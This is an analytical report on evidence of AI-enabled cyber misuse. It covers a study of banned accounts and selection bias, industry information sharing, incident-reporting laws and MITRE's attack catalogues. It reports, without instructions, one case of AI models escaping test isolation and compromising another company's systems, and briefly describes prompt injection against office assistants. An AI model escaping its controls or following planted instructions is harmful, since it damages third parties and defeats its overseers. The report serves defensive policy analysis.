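Short exposure and the rerouting of requests could account for most of the absence of cases on Fable, with some contribution from attackers who gave up. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing Fable's share of traffic and the number of malicious requests its classifiers stopped. Many blocked attempts and no successful ones would be evidence that the safeguards work. If there were few attempts, the safeguards would hardly have been tested, so a developer could not cite the lack of cases as evidence that they work.

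## Whether misuse is becoming more dangerous

Case reports can't show whether misuse is getting worse, but Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts comes closer (Guru et al., June 2026). The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year it covered to 56.1 per cent in the second. Some or all of that rise could come from changes in which accounts Anthropic caught and how it scored them.

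### How accounts entered the study

The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for cyber abuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account had to contain enough detail for Anthropic to classify the user's techniques. Someone who asked for malware once and gave up after a refusal probably left too little detail.

For each account, Anthropic summarized the activity, picked out the techniques used and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 tactics, the attacker's immediate goals, such as getting into a network or stealing data. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering every tactic and 482 techniques.

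An observation can be recorded even if no attack took place. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches that used eleven months of the same data, explains that the coding includes both people who had Claude write code for a technique and people who had Claude carry it out. Someone who has Claude write a password stealer and never uses it therefore counts the same as someone who runs it on a hospital's network.

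### How the risk score works

Anthropic scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up three parts. The last column of the table lists changes that could raise a score even if the attacker behaved as before.

| Part | Maximum | What it covers | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, intelligence about the person, attempts to avoid detection | Better intelligence, or a different version of Claude grading the skill |
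| Vulnerability | 35 | How much the model could help with the request, and which product the person used | Stronger models, more use of Claude Code |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible consequences, from classifier scores and investigators' judgement | New or more sensitive classifiers |

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues added them so that a case would still stand out if one was absent or unclear. Suppose someone builds working malware with Claude, and Anthropic scores the case 30 for threat and 30 for vulnerability but zero for impact because it has found no victim. The total is 60, whereas multiplying the scores would give zero.

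This is sensible for deciding which accounts analysts should look at first, but it also means the score can't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account with 20, 15 and 25 points also scores 60, although it might belong to a clumsy criminal who has already done serious damage.

Anthropic sorts the scores, which averaged 46.8, into low, medium, high and critical tiers. Verizon reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the 793 accounts in its version of the data, or at most seven, were high or critical. The full study has only 39 more accounts, so most of the accounts rated "medium or higher" were medium, and the headline result is mainly a shift from low to medium. It is not evidence of a surge in attackers like GTG-1002, which scored 100.

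### What attackers asked for

Most people in the study wanted help with preparation. Guru and colleagues found that 574 of the 832 accounts (69 per cent) used Claude to develop capabilities, and nearly all of those wrote malware. About 65 per cent wanted to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network.

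The 54 accounts with lateral movement averaged a score of 56.4, almost ten points above the overall average, and no other technique was as good a marker of a high score. However, Guru and colleagues write that their scoring gives lateral movement one of the highest weights. The link may therefore be partly built into the score, and it would be circular to cite it as independent evidence that lateral movement is dangerous.

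Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, and so accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in it. The correlation for the number of techniques was similar, at 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30, no more than some low-risk accounts, and Guru and colleagues think what set it apart was how it chained them together, which ATT&CK has no entry for.

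The weak correlation with skill may partly reflect measurement error, because Claude graded skill from people's prompts and use of tools. It could underrate a competent hacker who types lazy requests or overrate a beginner who pastes in an expert's instructions. Such errors would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a great deal.

### Testing the trend

The rise is probably not due to chance. If there were about 416 accounts in each half-year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase of 22.6 percentage points runs from about 16 to 29 points. A change in how the accounts were selected is much harder to rule out.

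Let *R* be the number of riskier accounts (medium or above) among everyone who abused Claude for hacking in a half-year, and *O* the number of other accounts. Let *r* be the chance that a riskier account enters the data, and *s* the chance that one of the others does. The data then contain *R* × *r* riskier accounts and *O* × *s* others, so the odds of finding a riskier account are

odds in the data = (*R* / *O*) × (*r* / *s*)

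These odds were 0.335/0.665, or 0.504, in the first half-year and 0.561/0.439, or 1.278, in the second, so they rose by a factor of about 2.54. The same rise would appear with no change in the real mix of attackers, *R*/*O*, if riskier accounts' chance of entering the data, relative to that of the others, had risen by that factor.

The share of riskier accounts in Anthropic's data could rise even if nobody's behaviour changed. Suppose that 2,000 accounts abuse Claude in each half-year, 670 of them riskier and 1,330 not. In the first half, 20 per cent of each group enter the data, which gives 134 riskier accounts and 266 others, so the riskier share is 33.5 per cent. In the second half, Anthropic gets better at catching the riskier accounts, and 50.8 per cent of them enter the data, while the figure for the others stays at 20 per cent. The data now include 340 riskier accounts and 266 others,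 so the riskier share is 56.1 per cent.

A factor of 2.54 sounds like a lot, but an account has to pass two filters, detection and the requirement for enough detail. If each became 1.6 times more favourable to riskier accounts, the combined effect would be slightly more than 2.54. A smaller change in selection would explain part of the rise:

| Factor by which *r*/*s* changed | Second-half share after correcting for the change |
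|---|---|
| 0.8 | 61.5% |
| 1 (no change) | 56.1% |
| 1.5 | 46.0% |
| 2 | 39.0% |
| 2.54 | 33.5% |
| 3 | 29.9% |

The top row covers the possibility that riskier accounts became harder to catch, which would make the real rise larger than the reported one. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, expect some attackers to respond to better monitoring by moving to models they can run themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) likewise warns that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do. Both still treat the trend as real, without considering whether better detection could have produced it.

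### Better detection

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The timing makes this plausible, because Anthropic was building its classifier for data extortion in August 2025, at the end of the first half-year. Such a classifier would mostly find people who steal data from real victims, and they tend to score higher than people who only tinker with malware.

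Detection can also affect the score directly. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals Anthropic uses to rate risk, and classifier scores feed into the impact part of the score. If Anthropic added a classifier halfway through the year, an account could score higher in December than an identical one did in April. The odds calculation doesn't include this scoring effect, so the two together could explain the whole rise even if selection changed by much less than 2.54.

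### Changes in products and scoring

Anthropic had just launched Claude Code when the study period began, and 80 per cent of the accounts in the study misused it. Growth in its use could raise the share of riskier accounts because misuse of it earns more points than misuse of the chat interface. It could also do so because a long coding session leaves a more detailed record than a few chat messages, which makes the account easier to classify.

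Growth in Claude Code probably explains less of the trend than better detection does. Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools. The median number of techniques per account was also 16 in both halves, and it would probably have risen if the records had become much more detailed.

Anthropic released stronger models during the year, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The vulnerability part of the score measures how much the model could help, so the same person making the same request could move from low to medium just because Claude had improved. That would be a real increase in danger, and important for anyone deciding whether to release the next model, but it wouldn't show that attackers had become more ambitious.

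Small changes in scores can also greatly change how many fall in each tier. If scores follow a bell curve, the share above a fixed cut-off rises from 33.5 to 56.1 per cent when the average increases by only about 0.58 standard deviations. Guru and colleagues don't report the standard deviation, but if it were 10 points, an average increase of about six points on the 100-point scale would be enough, and several of the inputs to the score may have changed.

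Guru and colleagues tested the score by removing technical skill from it, and the accounts stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on how Claude graded skill, but a ranking can stay the same while every score drifts upwards. To test the trend, Anthropic would need to score both half-years with the same classifiers and the same version of Claude, and Guru and colleagues don't say whether it did.

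### Accounts and actors

Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" almost interchangeably, and Verizon calls its 793 accounts "unique threat actors", although some may belong to the same group. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned, though this is an extreme example because the network resold access to people who wanted to copy Claude.

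Duplicate accounts are unlikely to explain the whole rise. With 416 accounts in the second half-year, about 233 would be riskier and 183 not. The riskier share would fall back to 33.5 per cent only if about 141 of those 233 were duplicates, leaving 92 separate actors. Guru and colleagues would probably have noticed repetition on that scale. A few groups with ten accounts each could still have inflated the trend, and would make the confidence interval wider than the one above.

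### Changes in behaviour

The techniques people used changed much less than the scores. Between the two half-years, account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent. Capability development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. Guru and colleagues call this a "subtle directional shift" and write that the most common techniques changed little.

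The study also attributes the growth in risk mainly to people who used Claude for activities such as lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and planting web shells, which are hidden programs for controlling a server. Lateral movement alone can't account for the rise. With 416 accounts per half-year, a rise of 22.6 percentage points is about 94 more accounts at medium risk or above, but only 54 accounts used lateral movement during the whole year. The other activities may make up the difference, but the study doesn't give half-year counts for them.

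The shift towards work inside networks is modest, but it is the study's best evidence of a real change, because it depends on what people asked for and not on how many points Anthropic gave them. It could still be a result of selection. If a new classifier brings more network intruders into the data, phishing's share falls even if phishers carry on as before. So the fall in phishing may not mean, as Mishcon de Reya takes it to, that attackers have moved on to more significant uses.

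### Findings that survive

Findings about what happened at least once are the safest. Selection can't create a case that doesn't exist, so people did seek Claude's help across all 14 tactics, and dozens sought help with lateral movement. (Errors in the summaries or the coding could remove a few of these.)

It is also fairly certain that people who abuse Claude use it more often for preparation than for lateral movement. Half of them could be using it for lateral movement only if those accounts were about 14 times less likely than the rest to enter the data. Anthropic has tried hardest to catch those accounts, so they are probably overrepresented. The finding doesn't extend to attackers who use private models.

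Guru and colleagues list an increase in the number of people using AI for hacking among their key findings, but their data don't support it. They chose the 832 accounts for their level of detail, so the count doesn't measure how many such people there are. The rise in risk is a fair description of the accounts that Anthropic caught and could classify. Risk has probably risen among attackers in general too, since Google's reports and Anthropic's later cases also suggest a rise, but the estimate of its size could be badly wrong.

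Nothing published since has settled the question. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread, which supports the idea of a real change. But the evidence comes from cases selected for novelty, and Anthropic gave no new figure to compare with the 56.1 per cent.

### Data that would separate a real rise from better detection

Anthropic could answer much of this without revealing how its detection works. It could start by publishing how many accounts it banned for cyber abuse in each half-year and how many of those it left out for lack of detail. That would show whether the second filter had changed.

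It could also run the classifiers it had in March 2025 on the accounts from the second half-year. If those classifiers caught 90 per cent of the low-risk accounts but only 45 per cent of the riskier ones, the new classifiers would have doubled the chance of catching a riskier account relative to a low-risk one. The corrected share of riskier accounts would then be 39 per cent, not 56.

Comparing accounts by how Anthropic found them would help test whether better classifiers explain the rise in the riskier share. If that share rose just as fast among accounts found through tips, which don't depend on the classifiers, better classifiers would be an unlikely explanation. There may be too few tips for a precise answer, and the outsiders who send them may also have improved their methods.

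A random sample of all accounts would avoid the detection problem, but it would have to be large because hackers are rare. If one account in 10,000 belonged to a hacker, Anthropic would have to examine 100,000 accounts to find about ten. It would also have to protect the other users' privacy. In a partial precedent, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR analyse grouped usage data after removing about 3 to 4 per cent of the conversations. Anthropic made the final decision about what to share.

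These comparisons will get harder because Anthropic has used the study's results to update its classifiers to catch more of the highest-risk accounts. If it repeats the study in 2027, the share of riskier accounts among those caught will tend to rise for that reason alone.

### Premise B

Premise B is that few AI-using attackers use models inside networks they have already entered, and that this share is stable. The study is the best available test of the premise, but whether the share is small depends on what counts as use inside a network.

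If it means lateral movement, the share is 6.5 per cent, and "few" seems right. A wider definition could include a technique called "data from local system", for which about 56 per cent of the accounts used Claude. Cardiet and colleagues describe this as taking data from the attackers' own systems, which would make it irrelevant to B, but Guru and colleagues mean data from compromised systems. The 56 per cent still can't be used, because it includes people who wrote data-stealing malware and may never have entered anyone's network. The 6.5 per cent has the same flaw to a lesser extent. To test B properly, Anthropic would have to count separately the people who had Claude act inside a victim's network.

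The second part of B is harder to defend. Guru and colleagues write both that the balance between early and late stages stayed stable and that more people asked for help operating inside networks. These statements can both be true because lateral movement made up only 0.7 per cent of all observations, so it could double and barely change the overall balance.

The study is also too small to show that lateral movement was stable. Suppose the study covered equal numbers of accounts in each half-year, and 20 of the 54 accounts with lateral movement came from the first half and 34 from the second. Lateral movement would have risen by a factor of 1.7, the same increase as in the headline risk figure. Yet if the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

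An assessor could therefore keep the claim that few of the people who abuse Claude use it for lateral movement, as long as the claim is dated March 2026. No published figure now clearly supports the claim that this share is stable. The small changes in technique and the cases from September 2026 are both evidence against it, though the study doesn't refute it.

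## What developers share privately and report to governments

Developers know more about misuse than they publish. They share some of the unpublished information privately, and outsiders see very little of what they share. Six American companies exchange information with one another under a voluntary agreement, and a few laws require developers to report serious incidents to a government.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

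The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in March 2025 all six companies signed an agreement to share safety information about the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
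- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own

Rivals that exchange information can break antitrust law, so the Forum spent the year before the agreement working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could share. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it does not describe how they work.

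The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, planning for incidents, strengthening safeguards, fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems, evaluating models, training them more safely, doing safety research and writing internal safety policies. Publishing what another company shared is not on the list. A developer might therefore drop a risk assumption because of something it learned from a competitor and be unable to explain why in its safety case.

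### From one developer to another

To see what can happen to information as it is passed on, suppose one member catches an extortionist who found a new way around its model's safeguards and used the model to break into nine companies. The member's analysts have the prompts that worked, the network addresses the extortionist used, the victims' names and a record of what the model did inside each network.

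The prompts fall under vulnerabilities. The addresses probably count as threat information, because they could help another developer notice the same person trying to manipulate its model. What happened to the nine companies doesn't clearly fit any category, so the member may leave it out.

The receiving company tries the prompts on its own model, finds that some of them work and trains a classifier to catch them. It also searches its logs for the addresses and bans two accounts. It isn't allowed to use the prompts to make its model better at programming, since that isn't a safety purpose. The company is now better protected, but it doesn't know how skilled the extortionist was or how much of the work the model did. Assumptions about attackers usually depend on those facts.

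### What "threats" leaves out

The agreement defines threats as attacks on the models themselves, whereas a threat report ordinarily covers harm to anybody. The agreement's definition clearly includes someone who steals access to a model or tricks it, but it may not include a propagandist with a paid account who asks for ordinary translations.

The boundary seems looser in practice. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress in written testimony (Meserole, 2026) that the private channel carries "threat intelligence" and covers chemical, biological and nuclear risks as well as cyber ones. The permitted uses also include profiling threat actors. Companies can also share information outside the agreement, as OpenAI did when it alerted Anthropic to a returning offender.

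Premise A is that an attacker without professional skill cannot complete a multi-stage intrusion, even with AI help. A single shared case could refute it if the case came with evidence about the attacker's skill and the victim's network. Test results shared as capabilities of concern would be weaker evidence, because a model that can complete an intrusion in a laboratory may still need a competent operator on a real network.

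The agreement is much less useful for premise B, about the share of attackers who use models inside networks they have entered, because the Forum does not describe any exchange of counts. Meserole wants sharing channels to concentrate on "signal rather than volume". This makes sense for an engineer who has to repair a safeguard, but it will not produce the counts that B needs. (Sharing also increases the overlap between companies' lists, which distorts estimates of how many actors they have all missed.)

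Private sharing could help more with premise C, that no one is making serious use of AI towards a biological weapon. A developer might tell five competitors about a suspected weapons project that it would never disclose publicly, because telling them poses less risk to its reputation. Members that had heard of no such project would then have somewhat better grounds for C than an outsider. How much better depends on whether members share such cases, which only they know.

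### What the Forum reports

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, including vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are biology or cybersecurity questions that could serve good or bad ends. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

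The Forum has not published the number of items members shared, an example of one, or any measured effect, such as a fall in the number of working jailbreaks. Its claim is plausible, since a company that receives a working jailbreak has an obvious use for it. But the claim would be true whether members had shared ten items or ten thousand. When Meserole described real misuse to Congress, he relied mainly on threat reports that Google and Anthropic had already published.

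It is also unclear how far sharing has spread beyond the six members. In February the Frontier Model Forum was planning a pilot with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this and exploring ways to share information with governments. In September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed neither a pilot nor a second progress report. Companies outside the Forum can use a separate incident-sharing scheme run by MITRE. Many developers also have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

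### Sharing on distillation

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel concerns distillation, in which somebody copies a model by training another on its outputs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a shorter version of the same story, reported that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

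Distillation fits the agreement's definition of a threat better than most misuse does, because the people responsible often break a developer's terms to access its model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats it as a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation is hard to detect because each of the usual techniques for doing it also has innocent uses. For example, a copier may ask a model to explain its grading of an answer in order to train another model, but a researcher may do the same with permission. Sharing information could help developers detect distillation if the same people approach several of them.

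The companies have a large commercial interest in stopping distillation. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that American officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. The companies' cooperation on this problem is therefore weak evidence that they share as much about crimes that harm other people. Three rivals that cooperate against cheaper competitors are also likely to worry about competition law, and Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share, especially about distillation.

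Distillation affects what threat reports can detect. If someone copies a model's hacking abilities and releases the copy openly, criminals can run it privately, so developers could find fewer cases of misuse while attacks become more common.

### What the law requires

By late 2026, several governments had passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents. The reporting triggers in these laws are mostly too narrow to cover the cases in threat reports.

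| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, and some cases of stolen models, lost control or deception by a model | State Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities | The law requires no disclosure |
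| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | EU AI Office | The office has no duty to publish reports |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

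The kind of critical safety incident most relevant to misuse is harm from a "catastrophic risk". To qualify, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

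The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would probably not have qualified, because Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins and published no estimate of the damage, and a person approved the critical steps. Anthropic's five biology cases would not have qualified either, because they involved no known harm.

Because the threshold applies to single incidents, it also misses smaller crimes that together cause great harm. If criminals used a model in 500 separate extortions that cost the victims $4 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but the developer would not have to report any of them. An assumption about how often misuse occurs could therefore become badly wrong without the developer having to file a report.

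California's law excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm. A developer therefore has to judge uplift before it knows whether it must report. The reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that investigates less will have less to report.

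A dispute over an accident at OpenAI shows how narrow California's SB 53 is. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident, probably because the law counts loss of control on its own as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

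Developers and members of the public can submit reports through a confidential website linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they are exempt from the state's public records law. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) adds that the state will publish anonymised, combined information every year from 2027. A summary with no incidents would provide almost no evidence about premise C, because an attempt to build a weapon does not have to appear in it if nobody is hurt.

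Another part of SB 53 may matter more for risk premises. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for new models, and it bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could break this rule by repeating a premise from its published assessment after learning from a competitor that the premise was false. An outsider would still have trouble finding out what the developer knew.

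New York's law is similar in scope. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues describe both states' laws as narrower than the EU's and limited to a handful of developers (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). In May, they could find no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting. Illinois has since passed a law that includes incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

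Under the EU AI Act, mandatory reports of serious incidents go to the EU AI Office if they involve the most capable general-purpose models, and to national authorities if they involve systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in employment or healthcare. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would consider serious.

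Under the EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, developers of systemic-risk models are also supposed to collect and analyse data on their models after release. This could produce the regular measurements needed to support premises about frequency. But the Code does not specify a method of analysis, so two developers could follow it and produce figures that aren't comparable.

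### Federal plans in the United States

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Similar centres already serve industries such as banking and energy. It is unclear whether the AI centre has begun work. Meserole did not mention it in June 2026, when he advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than build new ones.

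That month President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to frontier models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Officials can learn from early access what a model can do, but not who will misuse it.

A White House task force met on 12 November to discuss encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. Members also discussed standards for developers' reports, but adopted no rule. Reports from victims would be especially valuable because they could reveal attacks made with private models. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, found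 experts worried that the group would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises companies to share technical signs of cyberattacks with one another and the government, and protects them from some lawsuits when they do. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Companies could still share information after that, but their lawyers would have more reason to object.

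### Candour and disclosure

The Forum argues that voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting should stay separate, because companies will tell competitors about a weakness only if they trust that this won't lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial disadvantage. They will say less if telling a competitor about a near miss also creates a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum also warns that broad definitions would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, that vague ones would lead companies to count incidents differently, and that short deadlines would produce unreliable accounts. It wants mandatory reports for clearly defined serious incidents and voluntary sharing for early warnings.

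This argument is plausible, though the Forum offers no evidence that reporting laws have made AI developers share less, and its members benefit from narrow duties. OpenAI's request for a stronger law suggests that not every member fears such laws. The larger problem for a risk assessor is that early warnings, including failed attacks, suspicious projects and successful jailbreaks, would stay private under the Forum's approach. A mandatory report would come only after serious harm had shown that a premise was wrong.

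California's legislators argued the opposite when they passed SB 53. They found that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient to protect the public, and that mandatory, standardised reports were necessary. Mengesha and colleagues add that systematic monitoring of incidents has improved safety in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Without such monitoring, researchers depend heavily on news stories, which favour dramatic events reported in English.

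In one example, they searched a public database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries from 2024, representing two cases, and twelve from 2025, representing between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Most of the 2025 total must come from three entries that each covered many people, one of them based on figures from OpenAI, because the other nine described individual cases and safety tests. The increase shows that one company's statistics can reveal far more cases than the press had found, not that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

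Developers could keep much of what the Forum wants to protect confidential even if they had to publish totals. Every six months, a developer could report how many attempted intrusions it confirmed, how many continued inside a victim's network, and how much its models were used over the same period. These figures would help test premise B without revealing a working jailbreak or a victim's name. Requiring every developer to publish them would also reduce the disadvantage of publishing alone.

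## How MITRE's catalogues classify AI-related attacks

Developers' misuse totals are comparable only if the developers count the same behaviour under the same names. Two MITRE catalogues supply such names. ATT&CK describes what attackers do to computer systems, whether or not the attackers use AI. ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, describes attacks on AI systems.

### AI as a tool and AI as a target

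In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the attackers used Claude Code to search a victim's database for high-privilege accounts. In MITRE ATT&CK, this is Account Discovery, the same entry that would apply if a person had typed the query.

In one ATLAS case study, the AI system is the target. Zenity Labs describes how an outsider could manipulate Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, so that an employee who asks for a supplier's bank details gets fraudulent ones.

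Most misuse of chatbots and coding agents involves using AI against other systems, such as having a chatbot write malware or a coding agent break into a network, so it belongs in ATT&CK. Copying a model is an exception because the model itself is the target. ATLAS has a case study based on Anthropic's account of distillation, which is also available on PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries. Propaganda and laboratory biology don't fit well in either catalogue. MITRE has a separate framework for fraud, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page presents as a shared structure for describing incidents.

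The line between the two catalogues is getting less clear. According to a Japanese trade report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, MITRE added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents to ATT&CK in October 2026. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI system will read. An attack like the one on Copilot could now appear in both catalogues, so anyone who added up their cases might count it twice.

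### What an ATLAS entry contains

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Like ATT&CK, it groups techniques under tactics. In the July 2026 data, MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and links 14 of them to counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model.

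A technique's entry can also list case studies and defences, which MITRE calls mitigations. For example, technique AML.T0093 includes hiding malicious instructions in invoices or screenshots that an AI system will process. Attackers can use it for two tactics, getting into a system and staying there. The case study in PromptRiskDB's copy is a June 2025 demonstration by the security company Cato Networks, using a customer-support product. The entry marks it as an exercise, not a real attack. The copy lists no mitigations for this technique.

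Since September 2025, MITRE has also labelled techniques by maturity, meaning the level of evidence that they work or that attackers use them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in an authorised test attack or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

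These labels matter because ATLAS includes techniques that only researchers have tried. They are less necessary in ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as "grounded in real-world observations".

A label reflects documented evidence, which can lag far behind what attackers do. In the July 2026 data, reading a target company's technical blogs is labelled only Feasible, though it is hard to believe that no attacker has done it. Companies rarely know who reads their blogs, so a case is unlikely to be documented. A Feasible label is therefore weak evidence that attackers have not used a technique.

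A technique's label may not apply to its sub-techniques. Acquiring public AI materials is labelled Realized, but one of its sub-techniques, acquiring public datasets, is labelled only Demonstrated.

MITRE publishes the labels in a data file, so anyone can calculate the share of techniques at each level. That share can change even when attackers' behaviour doesn't. For example, if 40 of 100 techniques are Realized and MITRE adds 30 that researchers have only demonstrated at conferences, the Realized share falls from 40 to 31 per cent.

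### How material gets into ATLAS

Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies through MITRE's website. Many recent additions came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with member companies in 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the phase ending in April 2026 produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also set up a faster procedure for analysing major incidents, and ATLAS now has monthly releases.

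Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for their contributions. Five are banks, several sell security products or services, and one is Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list, although they can best see how people misuse their models. Their published reports can still provide case studies, as Anthropic's report on distillation did.

A third route is AI Incident Sharing, which MITRE (2024) launched on 2 October 2024. Anyone can submit an attack or accident involving an AI system, and a trusted group of organisations receives anonymised data about it. MITRE considers each submitter's organisation for membership of that group. The prospect of membership gives a company a reason to report one incident, but not to report all of them. Anonymising the data protects victims but can make it hard to tell whether two companies have reported the same attack.

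### Why the catalogues grow

Both catalogues have grown since the autumn of 2025. The ATT&CK figures here cover Enterprise, the largest part of ATT&CK, and begin with the October figures in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The later ATLAS figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which attributes them to MITRE's changelog.

| Catalogue and date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
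| ATT&CK v18, October 2025 | 14 | 216 | 475 |
| ATT&CK v19, April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| ATT&CK v20, October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |
| ATLAS, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| ATLAS, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 |

MITRE added 18 techniques to ATLAS in about two months, an increase of 27 per cent. On 27 October 2025 it also created a tactic for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another. Attackers were already doing this, but MITRE had decided that a catalogue about AI should now list it as a separate tactic.

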